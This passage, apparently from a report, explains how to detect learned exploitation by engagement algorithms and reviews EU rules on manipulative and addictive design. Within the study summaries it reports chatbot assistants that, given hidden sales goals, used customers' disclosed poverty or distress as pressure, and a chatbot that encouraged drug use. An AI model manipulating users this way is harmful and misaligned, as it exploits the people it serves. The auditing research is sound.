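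**Whose goal does it serve?** The legal scholar Ryan Calo sees a warning sign when a company that can influence people in these ways has interests that differ from theirs. Most systems serve both the company's goals and the user's to some extent, so the cases to examine are those in which the goals conflict. A Duolingo learner wants to speak Spanish, and the company wants daily users. An ordinary lesson serves both goals, but a token lesson to save a streak mainly serves the company. A shared goal doesn't fully excuse manipulation. Renzo argues that manipulating a person for her own good still denies her the freedom to choose whether and how to pursue it.

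The answers can conflict. The exercise app's guilt-inducing reminder might well still work after disclosure, since most people recognise a guilt trip. But if the users who opened it exercised no more than before and wished it would stop, it would serve only the company's goal, and they would not endorse it.

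## How to detect learned exploitation

Accusing a platform of exploiting its users takes evidence about what its algorithm does and to whom, and most companies publish only that some measure of use went up. Learned exploitation is a narrower charge than manipulation. An investigator who makes it has to show four things:

1. The policy changes what people do, compared with what they would have done without it.
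2. The policy came out of training, and nobody wrote it as a rule.
3. Its gain depends on a predictable weakness in how people decide.
4. People lose by it, in money, sleep or anything else they care about.

A rise in engagement in a randomised test shows only that behaviour changed. A better recommendation, a useful reminder and a trick that works on tired people can all produce the same rise. Most of the cases so far do not meet the full standard. RaCaS, the program that won the choice competition, does not meet the second condition because people wrote its rules. The bedtime reminders do not meet the fourth because nobody measured whether viewers were worse off.

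How much an investigator can show depends mostly on access. A company can run experiments on its own policy, researchers with willing users can compare a feed with what those users say they want, and everyone else has to work from records and test accounts.

### Three groups of drivers

Suppose a ride-hailing app can send each driver one prompt per shift, which reads "Keep going?" Staff wrote the words, and an algorithm trained to maximise hours online picks the moment. The company randomly divides its drivers into three groups and asks them all the next day whether they wish they had stopped earlier. These results are invented:

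| Group | Average shift | Drivers who later regret working so long |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.0 hours | 10% |
| Same prompt, random timing | 5.1 hours | 10% |
| Same prompt, learned timing | 5.6 hours | 22% |

Compared with the holdout group, the drivers who get no prompt, the whole system adds 0.6 hours in the learned-timing group. The random-timing group shows that a prompt at an arbitrary moment adds 0.1 hours, so choosing the moment adds the other 0.5. With 1,000 drivers in each group and a standard deviation of 2.5 hours across shifts, the standard error of a difference is about 0.11 hours, so chance could easily explain the 0.1 but not the 0.5.

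The regret figures suggest that the prompt does little harm by itself, but showing it at well-chosen moments adds 12 regretful drivers in every 100. Measuring regret is one way to check whether people would endorse the influence afterwards, and the other two groups serve as a baseline.

These averages may also hide a large effect on a minority of drivers. If the learned timing affected only a fifth of drivers, it would have kept each of them on the road for an extra 2.5 hours, and regret among them would have risen from 10% to 70%.

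The random-timing group shows that the prompt's timing matters, but not whether the timing was learned. An engineer might have written a rule that sends the prompt whenever a driver opens the log-off menu. To rule this out, the company can check its code or add a group that gets the policy as it stood before training. If the untrained policy does no better than random timing and the trained one adds half an hour, the timing was learned.

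### Whether the policy picks on a weakness

Longer shifts and more regret don't prove that the algorithm exploits a weakness. It might have learned to prompt drivers just before busy periods, and some drivers might regret a profitable evening because they missed dinner. To find out, the company can compare the situations in which the learned policy sends prompts with those in which a random schedule does. It can check whether the learned policy sends more prompts when people tend to decide badly or are about to escape the system's influence. For example, a driver may be tired, have earned less than usual that evening, or be about to log off.

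Suppose the learned policy sends 70% of its prompts to drivers who are behind on their usual earnings, while random timing sends 30% to such drivers. (These figures are invented too.) This could be because drivers who are behind keep working to make up the loss, or because a slow evening often comes before a rush. Drivers' earnings over the next hour would help distinguish these explanations. If drivers who stay on after a prompt earn more than usual, the prompt probably came at a useful time. The case for exploitation is much stronger if they earn less and regret staying.

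The random-timing group also lets the company measure how drivers who are behind respond to a prompt, without relying on anything the policy learned. Because chance decided when the group's prompts arrived, the company can compare drivers who got one while behind with drivers who were equally far behind and got none. If the prompt adds two hours for drivers who are behind and nothing for anyone else, the algorithm could have learned to exploit that difference.

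A policy can act more on people in a bad state without exploiting them. For example, a health app has good reason to message people who have been sitting all day. A system can also still act on a sensitive variable after it has been removed from the data. An algorithm with no measure of tiredness can use hours since log-in or the time a driver takes to respond. If the objective is known, a causal diagram of the system shows which of the user's states could raise the score, and so which ones to check.

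The company could also add a group that gets the learned timing with an explanation, such as "We sent this now because drivers who are behind on their earnings often keep working." If the average shift in this group fell to 5.2 hours and regret to 12%, most of the effect would have depended on drivers not knowing why the prompt came when it did. Another group could see an unrelated sentence of the same length, to check whether any extra text weakens the prompt.

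If disclosure changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. Drivers might be staying for good reasons, or the prompt might work even on people who see through it, as a guilt trip can. Whether drivers later regret staying would then be the better guide. A fall in hours isn't conclusive either, because some drivers may log off out of annoyance at the company even when staying would have paid.

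The walking app HeartSteps already had part of this design. *Did we personalize?* explains that for the first week after installation, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25% at each available moment. The algorithm then took over, but it had to keep the probability of sending between 20% and 80%. Every decision was therefore partly random, and the records contain suggestions sent and withheld in similar situations. A commercial platform could likewise keep a small share of its decisions random. Doing this permanently would be better than relying on an opening week, when the messages are new to people and may have an unusually large effect.

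### Telling learning from luck

An algorithm that explores at random will sometimes seem to have tailored its choices to a person when it has learned nothing about them. Suppose a driver's records show that she got most of her prompts on bad evenings. The policy may have learned that she is easiest to keep driving then, or a few early coincidences may have skewed it. *Did we personalize?* presents a method for distinguishing these cases and tests it on data from a HeartSteps trial with 91 users.

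Each night the algorithm updated its forecast of whether a suggestion would make a given user walk more. The researchers scored each user by the share of days on which this forecast was favourable. With no real effect, the score should tend to be around a half, so they counted a user as apparently personalised if it was at least 90% or at most 10%. After they set aside people who had too little usable data, 18 of the remaining 63 met this standard. They then worked out how often an algorithm with nothing to learn would do as well:

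1. They fitted a model of each user's step counts, including the effect of suggestions.
2. They set that effect to zero, but kept the user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in her walking.
3. They reran the algorithm on the resulting simulated user, so that its random choices came out differently.
4. They repeated this 500 times for all 63 users and counted the apparently personalised ones in each rerun.

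About 20% of the reruns had a more extreme count than the real trial's 18. On that measure, the apparent personalisation could be luck.

But the total of 18 combines users whose forecasts were consistently favourable with users whose forecasts were consistently unfavourable. In the real trial, 17 were favourable and one was unfavourable. Every one of the 500 reruns had fewer than 17 favourable cases and more than one unfavourable case. The algorithm does seem to have learned that suggestions helped many people. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and its conclusion can depend heavily on whether the two kinds of user are counted together or separately.

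They also tested whether the algorithm had learned to use particular facts about a user. For each day, they changed one fact, kept the rest the same and checked whether the forecast went up or down. For 39 of 60 users, the forecasts consistently depended on how variable their recent walking had been. That was more users than in any rerun where this fact made no real difference. Location also passed this test, though only 12 users had enough data. The designers had expected recent app use to matter too, but it did not pass. Only 4 of 43 users showed a consistent pattern, fewer than the reruns produced by chance.

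An investigator looking for exploitation could apply the same test to statements such as "has been driving for eight hours" or "is behind on tonight's earnings". If the policy consistently favours prompting when the statement is true, and this preference rarely appears in reruns without a real difference, chance is a poor explanation. The test doesn't show whether what the algorithm learned is harmful. It also relies on the fitted model of behaviour and holds most of the user's circumstances fixed, although earlier suggestions may have changed some of them. It requires access to the algorithm, which outsiders seldom have.

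### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

Researchers can recruit a platform's users, record what the platform selects for them, and ask what they think of it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

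The chronological tweets are a baseline that reflects the user's own choice of accounts. If someone follows only angry people, both sets will be angry, and the algorithm isn't the cause. But a difference between the sets wouldn't prove exploitation, because a user might prefer the angriest posts from the accounts she follows and have no way to ask for them. The researchers therefore also asked users about each tweet.

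People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those from a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm therefore increased use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less.

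This is good evidence of a mismatch between use and stated wishes for one kind of content, but the overall result is slight evidence against a mismatch. Milli and colleagues see the mismatch they found as support for the theory that such algorithms exploit automatic reactions. It fits that theory, but the audit didn't test whether people were less able to resist angry tweets when tired or distracted. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

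Stated wishes are also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people may endorse a feed that caters to their prejudices. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets its owner rated highest, anger and partisanship fell. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

People may also make themselves sound better in surveys than they are. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person rather than for themselves. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds drew on more reliable sources. However, Kim and colleagues left out four people whose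 behaviour matched their stated wishes, because they wanted to study how people explain a gap between the two, so their results can't show how common that gap is.

Outsiders can also run experiments with willing users, without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a browser extension that intercepts what Facebook, X and Reddit send to a user's computer and can reorder posts or add new ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five alternative ranking algorithms or to a control group. Outsiders could use the same tool to create the groups in the driver example, for instance by showing some people posts in the platform's order and others posts in random order, then asking both groups about regret.

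Losing participants is a serious problem for such experiments. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. It also worked only in a desktop browser, so it couldn't reach most late-night scrolling on phones. Reordering the posts on a user's screen tests what the algorithm selected, but not what it would learn if the company trained it towards a different objective.

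### Records, requests and test accounts

An investigator without the company's help or a large group of volunteers can start with users' records. Users can donate their histories or request them under privacy law, as the British drivers did in Binns and colleagues' study of Uber. These records show what happened to people and when. In the prompt example, they might show that most prompts came late in bad shifts. They can't show what the same driver would have done without the prompt, and they rarely include the options the system evaluated but didn't choose.

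Test accounts allow some comparisons that records don't. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, explains that researchers infer how a closed system works from its responses to controlled behaviour. A "sock-puppet" audit does this with automated accounts, and a crowdsourced audit with real people. A researcher could run pairs of automated accounts that are identical except that one scrolls at 2 a.m. and hesitates before closing the app. If that account repeatedly gets more notifications, the system responds to signs that a user is tired or about to leave. The researcher would need many pairs, because feeds differ by chance and an account's early clicks can change what it is shown later.

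Test accounts run by bots can show that a platform treats apparently vulnerable people differently. Showing how this affects those people requires other evidence, because a bot can't be tired, feel regret or stay longer than it meant to.

Chatbots are easier to probe, because a tester can state a customer's weakness in one sentence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shop and service assistants whose operators give them a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and cited "how tight things are right now" as the reason.

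The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, and then made the other one the operator's goal. They also sent every message in two versions, one that disclosed a weakness and one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Judges then marked replies that used the disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure to do what the operator wanted. The targeting effect is

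(exploitation with the goal − without it, for the vulnerable customer) − (the same difference for the other customer).

If the goal raised such replies from 2% to 15% for the customer short of money and from 2% to 5% for the financially comfortable one (invented figures), the effect would be 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the comfortable customer's increase removes from the estimate any pressure that the model applies to everyone.

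Across nine models with downloadable weights, the measured effect was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. It was −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so the models did not exploit every weakness. Of all 15 models tested, 12 used distress or money trouble to push the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed it.

In these tests, the instruction only told the model to get the customer to choose an option. Nobody told it to use the customer's poverty, so it must have learned that tactic in training. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what customers then chose, so the harm remains an inference. An outsider testing a real company's assistant could send both versions of the message but couldn't remove the goal, so she would have only half of the comparison.

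### Looking for drift in how people choose

Another approach looks for the algorithm's effects on people's behavior instead of examining the algorithm itself. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes detecting manipulative reward schedules from users' choices. It studies a two-option reward game and a game in which players must sometimes hold back from pressing a key. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned to bias people's responses in the same kinds of task.

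The method builds on *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025). A recurrent network predicts the next choice from an internal state that it updates after each choice and result. Most such networks are too large to interpret, but Ji-An and colleagues found that networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices of animals and people better than standard psychological models did.

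A network this small lets us study where a person's choices are heading. We can express her preference between two options as a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks one over the other. A logit of 0 means even odds, and positive and negative values favour opposite sides. If she keeps picking the left option and gets nothing each time, her preference shifts by less and less until it settles at a level called a fixed point, or attractor.

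The proposed audit has three steps:

1. Fit a small network, with four units in this case, to each user's record of choices and rewards.
2. Calculate the level at which her preference would settle if one option kept failing to pay.
3. Compare it with the range found in people whom no one is trying to steer, and flag users who have drifted outside it.

In the two-option game, this fixed point moved from −0.24 without the adversary to +1.11 with it, equivalent to a change from 44% to 75% in the probability of choosing one of the options. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly. The adversary seems to have altered how people respond to unrewarded choices more than how they respond to rewarded ones. This would fit Dezfouli and colleagues' finding that, once a player had settled on the target, an occasional win was enough to keep her there.

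George and colleagues also report that the fixed point people start with predicts how far the adversary can move them, with a correlation of −0.60. This is usually read as the starting point accounting for 36% of the variation in susceptibility. Separately, 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. If the prediction holds up, a platform could use it to protect susceptible users in advance or to choose whom to target.

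There is reason to be cautious about that correlation. Its slope is −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that susceptibility was measured as the change in a person's fixed point. Change tends to correlate negatively with the starting value, because someone whose first estimate is too low by chance will usually appear to rise. If the two estimates were equally variable and unrelated, the slope would be −1 and the correlation about −0.71, which is not far from the reported figures. A better test would use one part of a person's early choices to predict the adversary's success and another part as the baseline for measuring the change.

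A large shift in a fixed point can also mislead. A fixed point is where a person would end up if the same event happened over and over, so if the event is rare, she may never get near it. In the key-pressing game, the fixed point for the rare symbols that call for restraint went from −2.81 to +1.32, but in Dezfouli and colleagues' version of that game, the adversary caused only about two extra errors in 350 symbols.

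Laboratory tasks don't justify George and colleagues' claim that their method is the first "deployable" auditing framework of its kind. In these tasks, the subject has two possible actions, and the researchers can see the rewards and know that an adversary is present. On a video feed, the user has thousands of options, and nobody can say exactly which videos rewarded her. The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before their small networks beat simpler models, or about 350 in one mouse task when the networks were also trained on other animals' data. A platform has that many clicks from each user, but they come from months in which her job, her friends and the platform itself have changed.

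To count as a detector of learned exploitation, a method would have to work on real records from several policies, some known to be harmless and some known to exploit people, without the analysts knowing which were which. The main result to check would be how often it misclassified a harmless policy as exploitative.

### False alarms and moving targets

People change how they choose whenever they learn something. A driver who discovers that the airport queue pays well will tolerate more empty waits there, which moves her fixed point just as steering would. If the reference range covers 95% of ordinary users, a check on a million drivers will flag about 50,000 of them even if the app isn't exploiting anyone. Comparing the share of users flagged under the policy with the share flagged in a holdout group would be more informative, since ordinary learning should affect both.

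False alarms are a bigger problem when exploitation is rare. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales pressure from the reply alone with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models averaged 62% at best. But they tested the detectors on equal numbers of exploitative and other replies. If only 5% of real replies were exploitative and a detector were right 79% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag about 40 of every 1,000 replies and wrongly flag about 200. A detector with that error rate is good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but not for accusing a company.

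Hidden objectives are harder to deal with than hidden tactics. When Jiang and colleagues told the assistants to conceal the goal and write like neutral advisers, the detectors could no longer distinguish a push that came from the operator from one that came from the model's own habits. They ranked a pair of such replies correctly only 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%, but an auditor can't know in advance every style operators will use. Proving who is responsible for exploitation may need different evidence from detecting it, and probably requires seeing the company's instructions or objective.

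A policy that keeps learning may also have changed by the time an audit ends. HeartSteps, for example, updated its estimates every night. For investigators to study harm from last month, a company would have to save copies of the policy, the inputs to each decision, and the probability of each action the policy could have taken. Investigators could then rerun the old policy on the same situations or on altered ones.

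A company that knows which measure an auditor uses can improve its score on that measure without reducing the harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) lists ways for a recommender to do this, such as showing the same harmful post with a different thumbnail or in paraphrase, or changing the labels that the auditor's software reads. It notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has identified the gaming of recommender systems as a major risk. If the company added the audit score to an optimizer's objective, the optimizer could find such loopholes without anyone intending it. Auditors can make gaming harder by checking outcomes that the platform doesn't control, such as sleep or answers to an independent survey.

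### When behaviour alone cannot identify the cause

Some questions can't be answered from behaviour, however much of it an investigator collects. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple kind of bias. A user who overlooks four rewards in ten experiences options that pay 50% and 25% of the time as paying 30% and 15%. An unbiased user whose options really pay 30% and 15% has the same experiences, so if both users learn in the same way, they make the same choices with the same probabilities. An investigator who sees only the choices can therefore only guess which user made them. When Biechy and colleagues tried standard classifiers on simulated records, accuracy stayed at 50%.

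The proof applies to an observer who doesn't know what reward each option gave. An outsider who has a driver's log-in times but no record of her offers is in roughly this position, and can't tell whether she is chasing losses or has learned that business picks up after ten. A company that logs its offers is in a better position. In the simulations, an observer who could see the rewards did learn which user was biased.

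Changing the rewards a user receives can sometimes reveal a bias. Some people discount bad results for an option they already believe in, which is a form of confirmation bias. If the option suddenly stops giving rewards, an unbiased user soon switches to another, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds separated the two types almost completely. The test doesn't detect users who overlook some of their rewards, because the option no longer gives any rewards to overlook.

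Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to real people. They point out that 16 failures in a row would drive users away, that nobody has validated the models on humans, and that a user who seems biased may turn out to be right. They would prohibit invented outcomes and rely on consenting participants and evidence that people can check. In the driver example, the company could show a random half of drivers their actual earnings for the past hour next to the prompt. Those with good reason to continue would mostly do so. If many others went home, and fewer of them regretted their evening, the learned timing had probably worked because drivers misjudged how the shift was going.

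## European rules on manipulative and addictive design

Most European rules on manipulative design cover a design's effects as well as the intentions behind it. A rule against only deliberate tricks would miss most of the exploitation that algorithms learn, because nobody planned it. Regulators seldom have experiments that show what an algorithm has learned, so their cases depend heavily on what the law requires them to prove.

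On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed further rules, the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it and could change it substantially.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly without member states having to write it into national law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the real reason for the switch is that the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

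Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. An authority would not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate. If a bandit algorithm settled on a manipulative screen, the company would still be operating that screen, so Article 10 seems to cover patterns that an algorithm learns as well as those that people design.

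An annex lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counts ten, from fake notifications to free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also mentions false claims of low stock, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked extras. EU law already bars pre-ticked boxes for paid extras such as travel insurance.

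The list should make enforcement much easier. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), existing consumer law often prohibits such designs already, but authorities have had to show that they are unfair through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread anyway. A 2022 study for the Commission, cited in BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, found at least one such design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps.

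A list of banned designs works less well against an optimizer, which can find a manipulative design that isn't on it. The Commission could add new designs without asking Parliament for a new law, but someone would have to notice them first. Until then, authorities would have to rely on the general ban and argue about whether a design is likely to manipulate people.

### Personalised prices

Article 13 would restrict prices based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. It would ban such prices where they are "reasonably likely to cause harm", but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out.

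An algorithm could easily learn to exploit vulnerable people without meeting that condition. Suppose a shop's algorithm detects that people who order between 1 and 4 a.m. will accept prices 15% higher. Some of them may be drunk, ill or desperate, but the system stores only order times and acceptance rates. The shop could truthfully say it didn't know that any of these customers were vulnerable. Requiring shops to check who pays more would solve this problem, but they might then have to collect the sensitive data that Article 13 spares them from collecting.

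The proposal also leaves unclear who would count as vulnerable. It refers to disability, age, credulity, or any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), four legal scholars welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, not just members of fixed groups. Domínguez de Olazábal gives exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure as examples. But ordinary tiredness at 2 a.m. may not be grave enough to qualify, even though a learning system could exploit it.

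On the other side, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association CCIA, calls the definition vague and warns that it could force services to monitor people for signs of addiction or money trouble. Article 13 addresses part of this objection by not requiring extra data. But the definition also matters in other parts of the act, where the worry seems reasonable.

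In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a ban on any personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Its proposal is narrower and bans advertising based on profiling only if it targets people the trader knows to be minors or uses specially protected data, such as health data.

### An off switch for addictive features

The European Parliament asked for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term appears for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts, the parts that create legal duties. The texts are the Digital Fairness Act and the proposed KIDS Act on children's safety online.

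Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The AI interactions are those in which a system simulates a personal relationship to keep someone talking, according to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft. The draft also covered notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

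Companies would have to let adults switch these features off. As Stanciuc describes it, the duty applies to features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or that it could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Here too, the duty can apply without intent. A company that runs thousands of A/B tests can foresee more than most, but a foreseeability standard also gives it a reason not to ask users whether they regret the extra time.

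Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the term consumer law uses for choices such as whether to buy. This matters for free services because someone who watches videos until 3 a.m. has bought nothing, but the law would treat her staying as a decision that a trader can unfairly distort. Sibony and colleagues point out that authorities and courts had already moved towards this reading, so the act would mainly settle the matter.

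The off switch would let a Duolingo learner turn off her streak, but it would do less for viewers like those in the bedtime-reminder experiment. With autoplay and endless scrolling off, a viewer would have to choose to see the next video, but the recommender could still pick that video to keep her watching. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem" from business models driven by engagement. If they are right, a system that loses one feature but keeps the same objective will search for another way to raise its score.

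### Who should have to press the switch

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone. It decided against this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design, test and profit from. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for such features to be off by default.

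She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, since it covers only people who answered the consultation and already favoured action. The evidence on how people use settings is better. Twitter users rarely change their notification setting, and court documents suggest that TikTok's time-limit tool barely reduced teenagers' use. A protective setting that users have to find and turn on will probably change little for most of them, whereas if autoplay were off by default, people who like it could turn it back on in seconds.

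Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that, as with cookie banners, companies will make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law. Article 29 would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with these rules. It should prevent a company from hiding the switch deep in its menus, but it wouldn't make users look for it.

Consumer groups don't all share this criticism. The day before the proposal was published, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supported it as a way to give people back control over their time and money online. Euroconsumers was more concerned about enforcement, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026).

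### The dispute over the word "addictive"

ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, even according to the EU's own research, and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that if "addictive" means leading to excessive use, books and television might also qualify.

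ITIF is right that social media addiction is not a recognized diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling and gaming disorders but none for social media. ITIF is also right that heavy use doesn't prove compulsion, since people spend hours on things they love.

But a consumer rule doesn't have to depend on a diagnosis. The law already restricts high-pressure selling, whether or not the customer is ill. The relevant question for Article 17 is whether a feature leads people to use a service more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study of social media and Bao's study of one-minute dramas both suggest that unwanted use is common. Neither shows how much of it comes from autoplay or a streak, so the evidence for acting on particular features is weaker than the evidence for the general problem. "Unwanted use" would be a more accurate term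 than "addictive design", and an authority could measure it by asking people beforehand how long they mean to stay.

The same dispute affects the estimated benefits. The impact assessment estimates them at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of people's lost time. 张 reports that avoided financial losses would total €88.4 billion from 2025 to 2035, or roughly €8 to 9 billion a year, and that companies' continuing costs would be €678 million a year. Lost time therefore seems to account for about €5 billion of the yearly benefit. That amount depends on how many hours people would rather have spent elsewhere, but the financial benefit alone is more than ten times the estimated continuing cost.

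### What existing law covers

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) already forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble describes dark patterns as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect", so intent isn't necessary. The article's main limit is its scope, since it applies only to online platforms, which host and publish what their users post, and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers. An exercise app that publishes nothing from its users would probably fall outside it. Article 10 of the new proposal uses similar wording but would apply to any trader with an online interface.

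The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It has three conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
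3. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

In the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or the effect" seems not to. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission favours the wider reading, which doesn't require intent. It accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance by exploiting human feedback, even if its maker didn't intend it to. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will ultimately decide how to interpret the ban.

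The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval would be a strong candidate for this ban if a company released it, because encouraging people to take drugs is likely to cause significant harm. The exercise app's guilt-inducing reminder would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because an unwelcome push to open an app is not significant harm. Most of the field cases are closer to the reminder. The second condition is hard to prove without a holdout group, because an authority has to establish what people would otherwise have decided.

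The table gives a reading of each rule's wording. Courts have yet to test most of these points.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Does it require intent? | Would it cover a pattern that an algorithm found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Users of online platforms | No | Yes, unless consumer or privacy law covers the practice |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone | Unclear, probably not | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
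| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Consumers | No | Probably |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 (proposed) | Minors and vulnerable consumers | No, but the trader must know whom it is charging | Often not |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Consumers | No, if the trader could foresee the effect | Yes, if foreseeable, but users must switch it off |

Campaigners sometimes define manipulative design more narrowly than the law does. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* warns about systems that continuously learn how to keep users engaged, but it defines manipulative design as features "intentionally built" to steer people, which would exclude patterns a system learns.

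### Vague and overlapping terms

A year before the proposal, the law firm Goodwin complained in *A New Era of Digital Fairness* (2025) that EU laws describe dark patterns with different verbs, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort". It warned that this could cause confusion and parallel enforcement under different laws. Article 10 uses three of these verbs. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and judges would treat an open guilt trip differently depending on whether they think manipulation must be hidden.

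Some vagueness is useful against systems that keep finding new tricks, because a company, or its optimizer, can work out from a precise rule exactly what is still allowed. But vagueness also creates problems for honest companies. CCIA warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. That would be absurd, but a short exception for security messages would fix it.

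The relation between the general ban and the off switch needs clarifying more urgently. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature that users can disable under Article 17 could still be unlawful manipulation under Article 10. If it couldn't, companies could use the switch as a defence, and Article 17 might weaken the protection people already have.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. The case rests mainly on the act's requirement that platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess and reduce the risks of their services, including risks to mental health.

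The Commission named infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

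This approach suits learned exploitation better than a ban on manipulation does. The Commission has to show that the risk existed and that the company failed to assess it or do enough about it. It can do so without proving that anyone intended to manipulate users or identifying exactly what the algorithm learned. The remedies can also include changes to the recommender itself, which an off switch for autoplay doesn't affect. However, the duty applies only to the largest services, so it wouldn't cover a small companion app that sends messages begging users to stay.

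In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. They don't require the company to change anything, but a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Why consumer law does not protect drivers

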